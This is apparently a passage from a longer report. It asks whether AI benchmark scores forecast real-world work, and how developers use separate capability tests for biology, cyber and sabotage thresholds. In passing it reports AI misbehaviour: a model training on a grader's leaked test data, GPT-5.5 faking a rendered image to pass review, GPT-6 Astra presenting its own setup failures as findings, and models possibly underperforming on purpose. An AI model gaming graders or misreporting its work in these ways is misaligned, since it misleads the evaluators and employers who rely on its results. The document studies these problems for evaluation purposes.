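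## Whether benchmark scores forecast performance at real work

A forecast in the competition is correct if it matches the scores on another benchmark. The company with the month-end accounts cares about a different result, such as whether its accountant will sign off the books. Psychologists call the agreement between a test score and such an outcome criterion validity. The outcome, called the criterion, has to matter in its own right, and someone has to measure it independently of the test. If the same language model graded both a coding benchmark and the code that agents wrote at work, its bias towards a certain style would raise both results, and the benchmark would look more predictive than it is.

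A benchmark score can be compared with a criterion measured at about the same time (concurrent validity) or later (predictive validity). Caban (2026) explains in *Measurement Without Validity* that for agents, predictive validity means the score forecasts performance after deployment.

Real work is the hardest kind of unmeasured task to forecast. For example, one freelance client supplied a voice recording and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement that would build trust in a tree-care company. Nobody can write an exact marking rule for trust, and the job requires drawing, animation and matching the visuals to the recording. Real jobs are also long, which gives an agent many chances to go wrong. A mistake in a company's accounts can end up in its tax return, whereas a wrong answer on a benchmark has no such consequence.

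### Work products compared by experts

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, is fairly close to an ordinary benchmark. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote self-contained tasks, such as producing a legal brief or a spreadsheet, based on their own work. Other experts compared a model's output with a professional's without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied.

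Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. GPT-5 scored 38.8%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*. The newsletter overinterpreted the change by likening it to an intern becoming a senior manager. A score of 50% doesn't mean equal performance, because two equally good workers who tie a fifth of the time would each win or tie 60% of comparisons. The score also doesn't show whether the losing products were slightly worse or unusable.

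Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and similar tests to come with gains in real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not mean that agents could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

A benchmark's choice of occupations also affects how well its scores forecast performance at real work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design and law. It leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on it in November 2026 but did badly at software engineering.

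### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or over 25 hours per project on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

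At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (Import AI (2026) gives Fable 5 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.)

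Some of that increase may come from the harness. For the July tests, the Center gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. The Center reports no score for an older model in the new harness, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the models.

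Two OpenAI models have results on both tests.

| Model | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |

A 32-point gain on GDPval came with two more completed projects, six instead of four. Scores near zero change slowly, but that explains only part of the difference between the two gains. GPT-5.2 would have completed about 15 projects if it had gained as much on the index as on GDPval, measured on the stretched scale that BenchPress uses. The index includes a lot of 3D design, video and audio work, so GDPval scores may forecast performance on office work better than on these projects.

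To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its threshold to match the human evaluators on four earlier agents, which had a combined rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, between two and three times the human figures, though it still ranked the models much as the humans did (rank correlation 0.90). In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the Center suspects that its automated judge often failed to properly operate the software needed for such checks.

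### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks usually count a change as successful if it passes automated tests. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and breaks nothing the tests don't cover. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared the two standards twice. In August 2025, it reported on 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, but reviewers found none of its passing solutions ready to use without changes.

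The larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked maintainers to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject human work. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code. The agents in the study also couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would, so an agent whose solution was rejected might have produced acceptable code after feedback.

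Public projects are also easier to prepare for than a company's private software. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks, such as correcting bills or calculating taxes, from private code that Specific Labs licensed from businesses. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 had the best result, succeeding in 38.8% of attempts. Because there were only ten tasks, each attempted eight times, the standard error could be about 5 to 15 points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

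### One employer's standard

Epoch AI used its own staff's tasks as a measure of real work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an Epoch AI researcher's attempt to hand over real tasks to AI, which failed at all of them. The organisation then set up a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would. They had one attempt per task and no human help.

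*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October 2026. They met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work. The most serious mistake can fall within the remaining 35%. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. An employer who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, regardless of how many other criteria it met.

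In Hong's November assessment, none of the six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra a "new standard for professional work". Both could be true, because a model can surpass every earlier one and still fall short of what an employer accepts.

Epoch's scores also understate progress in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that agents have mastered, the average score can stay flat while agents take over more of the work. It would be useful to report the number of removed tasks alongside the average.

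### General scores and scores from work

General benchmarks predict some of the differences between agents at work. In Zhu's leaderboard, GDPval scores correlated with academic scores almost as closely as with other work-related scores. In Epoch's October test, the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those. But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 performed roughly equally on Epoch's tasks, although Astra was three points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

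In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested 35 model configurations on routine business tasks, such as searching files and querying databases, and concluded that the usual benchmark rankings predict performance on this work poorly. Newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones. The study covered mostly small and medium-sized open models, and its 4,560 test items per model came from only 19 templates, so a model that had trouble with two or three templates could drop several places. Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI, also has an interest in promoting its own benchmark. The results give companies a good reason to test a cheap model on their own tasks, but they are weaker evidence about frontier agents.

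### Whether the trend in software extends to other work

METR is best known for measuring progress by task length. It times people on each task and estimates an agent's time horizon h, the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time. The probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In software, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

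In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR examined whether other fields showed the same trend. Horizons for programming contests, mathematics and science questions ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. At that ratio, an agent with a one-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds on tasks that required it to work through a screen. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR warned that the data for individual benchmarks were noisy.

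Agents' rate of improvement in software therefore predicted their rate of improvement in several other fields fairly well, but predicted the level they had reached in those fields very poorly. Similar growth rates also do not prove transfer, because developers were training models for all of these fields at the same time. METR compared mostly benchmarks, so even identical trends would not show how well agents perform at real work.

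The method does not work for freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken a professional, and found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. In the formula, β would be zero or negative, and h would have no useful meaning. Agents finish some coding and digital art tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecast that agents will soon handle "week-long tasks" may therefore hold for software but not for video editing.

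Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, ask whether AI progress comes as "crashing waves", with sudden gains on small sets of tasks, or as a "rising tide", with gradual gains on most tasks. To find out, they are having workers judge AI output on more than 3,000 labour-market tasks. A rising tide would make scores in one field a better guide to progress in others.

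### Why a high score may not lead to useful work

An agent can score well on benchmarks and still do a job poorly because its capability does not transfer. The transfer experiments make this plausible, since gains from training were usually much smaller outside the training environment. Epoch's results are also consistent with this. Its agents had the background and tools they needed and did well at coding and data analysis, but made poor judgements about what an experiment showed. Epoch's evidence is indirect, however, because nobody tested the same models on its tasks before and after their training in coding.

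The benchmark may instead leave out part of the job. METR's work with maintainers is the clearest evidence, because the same code passed one grading standard and failed the other. Simulated customers cause a similar problem. Caban describes a study that compared them with real people in four countries on τ-Bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine points depending on which language model played the customer, and the simulations overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Some omissions are larger. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

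An organisation may also be unable to use an agent that is good enough for part of its work. This can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index or at Epoch, where the testers supplied the files and software. It could explain why economic effects lag behind even realistic tests. Suppose a job takes a professional h hours, checking the agent's version takes c hours, and the agent's work is acceptable with probability p. If the professional starts again whenever it isn't, the expected human time is

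c + (1 − p)h,

which is less than h only if c < p·h. For a 25-hour project and Fable 5's 15.8%, checking would have to take less than about four hours. The calculation assumes that the checker catches every fault and that rejected work is worthless. A firm with clear standards and quick checks could save time with an agent that costs another firm time. Epoch began using AI for its basic charts once most came out right on the first try, which suggests that adoption can be quick when the output is easy to check. None of these studies gave the same agent to different organisations, however, so they can't show how much of the lag is due to the organisations themselves.

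The company with the month-end accounts could look for all three causes by having its bookkeeper and an agent close the same few months separately. If the agent has every document and still can't explain the £700 difference, it lacks the capability. If its answers match the bookkeeper's but the accountant rejects the entries because they lack supporting documents, the company's test has left out part of the job. If the accountant accepts the entries but approving them takes as long as making them, a better agent won't save much time until the company changes how it checks the work.

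## What separate scores can support in safety decisions

AI developers use capability tests for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for individual capabilities, commonly in biology, cyber attack and automated AI research. Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments, in which the developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes four thresholds, shortened here.

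| Area | A model reaches the threshold if | Main safeguards planned |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filters on dangerous requests, security for the model |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Similar protections for a wider range of uses |
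| Misaligned systems | It has enough trust, access and ability to carry out disastrous sabotage | Monitoring, published risk reports |
| Automated research | It can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Much stronger security, full logs of AI development |

Developers can't test most of these tasks directly. They use written plans, exam questions, harmless laboratory work and isolated copies of software instead, so every decision depends on inferring performance on untested tasks from performance on tested ones.

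### What success and failure show

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task under the conditions of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, describes a forecasting test in which the model found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic left such attempts out of the scores.

A failure is harder to interpret, because it shows that an ability is absent only if the test covers the ways the ability could appear and the model had suitable tools and made a full effort. In one test of optimizing computer code, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup in Anthropic's standard harness and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental one. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its safety tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best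 of several attempts. A model could also do badly on purpose, which Anthropic checks for separately.

Safety decisions also depend on how many attempts someone can make. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 78% chance of failing all 250 trials in a test, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A safety tester therefore has to worry about rare successes, even though the company with the month-end accounts wants an agent that almost never fails. Making many attempts can be cheap. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on about 1,000 runs that searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

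Some tests are useful mainly when the model fails, because a model that lacks one required skill lacks the whole ability. Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks this way until its models scored too high for the results to show that the models were below the threshold for automated research. Its decision on Mythos Preview then depended mainly on daily use of the model, along with other evidence such as a survey of 18 employees. One of them thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

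### Claude Mythos Preview

A cyber attack on software usually requires at least two abilities. The attacker must find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment.

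Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the gain on this untrained task is much larger than the small gains in the transfer matrices. But hacking has a lot in common with programming, and outsiders can't check how much security work the training data contained. Code, reasoning and autonomy also improved together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

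General improvements can have a sudden effect on a task with many steps. If an exploit takes ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes 0.6% of exploits. If its success rate per step rises to 90%, it completes 35%.

The Firefox test left out several of the browser's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic ran the test again without those flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than it had in the original test, so its first score had understated what it could do. Based on a few records, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised the two best flaws but couldn't exploit them, and explored the others more thoroughly once those two were removed.

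A single "cyber" score would have shown different results depending on the tests behind it. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, the score rose from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview. On Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, Mythos Preview solved everything it was given, so that test could not have measured further improvement. An average of the two would have missed most of the change in exploit writing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough when Mythos Preview came out.

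Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single cyber index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). However, most of the benchmarks measure exploit writing, and Epoch AI found the improvement in finding flaws much less clear.

Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to selected organisations that were securing their software, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

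The distinction between writing exploits and finding flaws matters for decisions about defence. When AI agents get better at writing exploits, software makers have less time to fix a known flaw before someone uses it. They have reason to search their own code sooner when agents get better at finding flaws. Someone who saw only a seven-month jump in "cyber" ability might assume both skills had improved equally.

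Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result supports conclusions about small, weakly protected networks. The model failed in a simulated industrial system, but its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so it might have succeeded with a higher limit. In other tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute directed the model to attack vulnerable networks and gave it network access, and the model carried out multi-stage attacks.

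Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners, largely because of these abilities. It said its scaling policy had not required the restriction, so it made the decision by judging the evidence, not because a score had crossed a formal threshold.

### Known weapons, novel weapons and novices

Anthropic reached different conclusions about Mythos Preview for its two biology thresholds. It found it hard to be confident whether the model reached the threshold for known weapons, and applied strong safeguards. It judged that the model did not reach the threshold for novel weapons. Experts had found the model good at bringing together published research but poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. Their median rating of how much it would help an attacker was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and nobody gave it a 4. A single biology score would have combined the model's skill at bringing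 research together with its weakness at judging plans.

A threshold's wording can also make it cover too many models. In April, the threshold for novel weapons referred to "significantly" helping dangerous groups. Anthropic noted that a literal reading would include many models that merely make people more productive. It revised the threshold in May, and version 3.4 refers to replacing scarce experts.

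High scores on biology questions may also be weak evidence of practical help. On a test of virology questions with images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, while experts averaged 0.221. Yet when biologists with PhDs used it to write a laboratory procedure, their plans contained an average of 4.3 errors that would each have ruined the work. Plans written with the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 such errors, so Mythos Preview probably helped more, but only 12 people used it and 10 used Opus 4.6.

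*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in a real laboratory, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

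This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In an analysis it added after seeing the results, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

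The trial can't show how much a model released in 2026 would help a novice. The 2025 models often suggested the wrong materials, and a better model would make fewer such mistakes, so that obstacle may have shrunk. Other obstacles may remain. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case.

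The trial is better evidence about the benchmarks than about later models. The team chose models with high scores on biology benchmarks, but those models gave no large advantage in the laboratory. A developer therefore can't treat a later model's higher score on the same benchmarks as proof of more practical help, or use this trial to dismiss that score. Finding out whether the later model helps more would take a new trial, and this one was published six months after the laboratory work ended, when newer models were already available.

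### The case for separate thresholds

An overall capability score does not show which safeguards to use, though a single threshold might seem safer because general improvements can raise several dangerous abilities at once. A developer that filters requests about weapons still needs another safeguard, such as monitoring its own agents, against a misaligned agent sabotaging its research. That monitoring does not stop customers from misusing the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A developer can use safeguards like these, which leave most other uses unaffected, only if it knows which fields are dangerous.

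Separate tests can also show where a model fails. ExploitBench, which appeared after Mythos Preview, splits exploit writing into 16 abilities that a program can check. Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got further. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of exploit for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did so in the same harness, though one did for two flaws in a private harness. A developer that knows where a model gets stuck can watch that step in the next version. An average score would hide that step, as in the earlier three-step bookkeeping example.

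### Margins, retesting and combined tests

Developers can allow for uncertain tests by leaving a safety margin, adding safeguards before a model reaches a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could keep the existing safeguards for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That distance is hard to measure. In 2024, Anthropic said that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer its policy then called for, and that it could not confidently predict such buffers with its methods.

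Mythos Preview suggests that the margin should be wide. To absorb a jump seven months ahead of trend, a developer that tests every six months would need a margin worth about 13 months of normal progress, or 19 months at the upper end of Epoch's interval. The choice of measure also matters. In the ten-step example, the model's 60% success rate on each step gives a much earlier warning than its 0.6% completion rate for whole exploits, which makes it seem far from dangerous.

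Another remedy is to retest every dangerous capability after a general improvement, even if the developer did not train for any of them. An overall score can help the developer decide when to retest. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period before Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on where the comparison started. Such a change can't show which capability has become dangerous, and forecasts for a model stronger than all earlier ones are unreliable, so the developer still has to run the separate tests. The developer should also retest when there is a new harness or a later version of the same model. An early version of Mythos Preview, for example, was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the April version was clearly ahead.

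Developers can also use tests that combine capabilities, because real misuse usually requires more than one. The network simulations require a model to plan, find flaws and exploit them in sequence. In biology, Anthropic used a design task from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics that requires data analysis, programming and biological knowledge. Mythos Preview's average result was better than those of three-quarters of the 57 people who had taken the test. But the task had a clear goal and took a few hours, while the experts' doubts were about open-ended planning. A combined test can therefore make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is if the test leaves out the ability that limits the model in real use.
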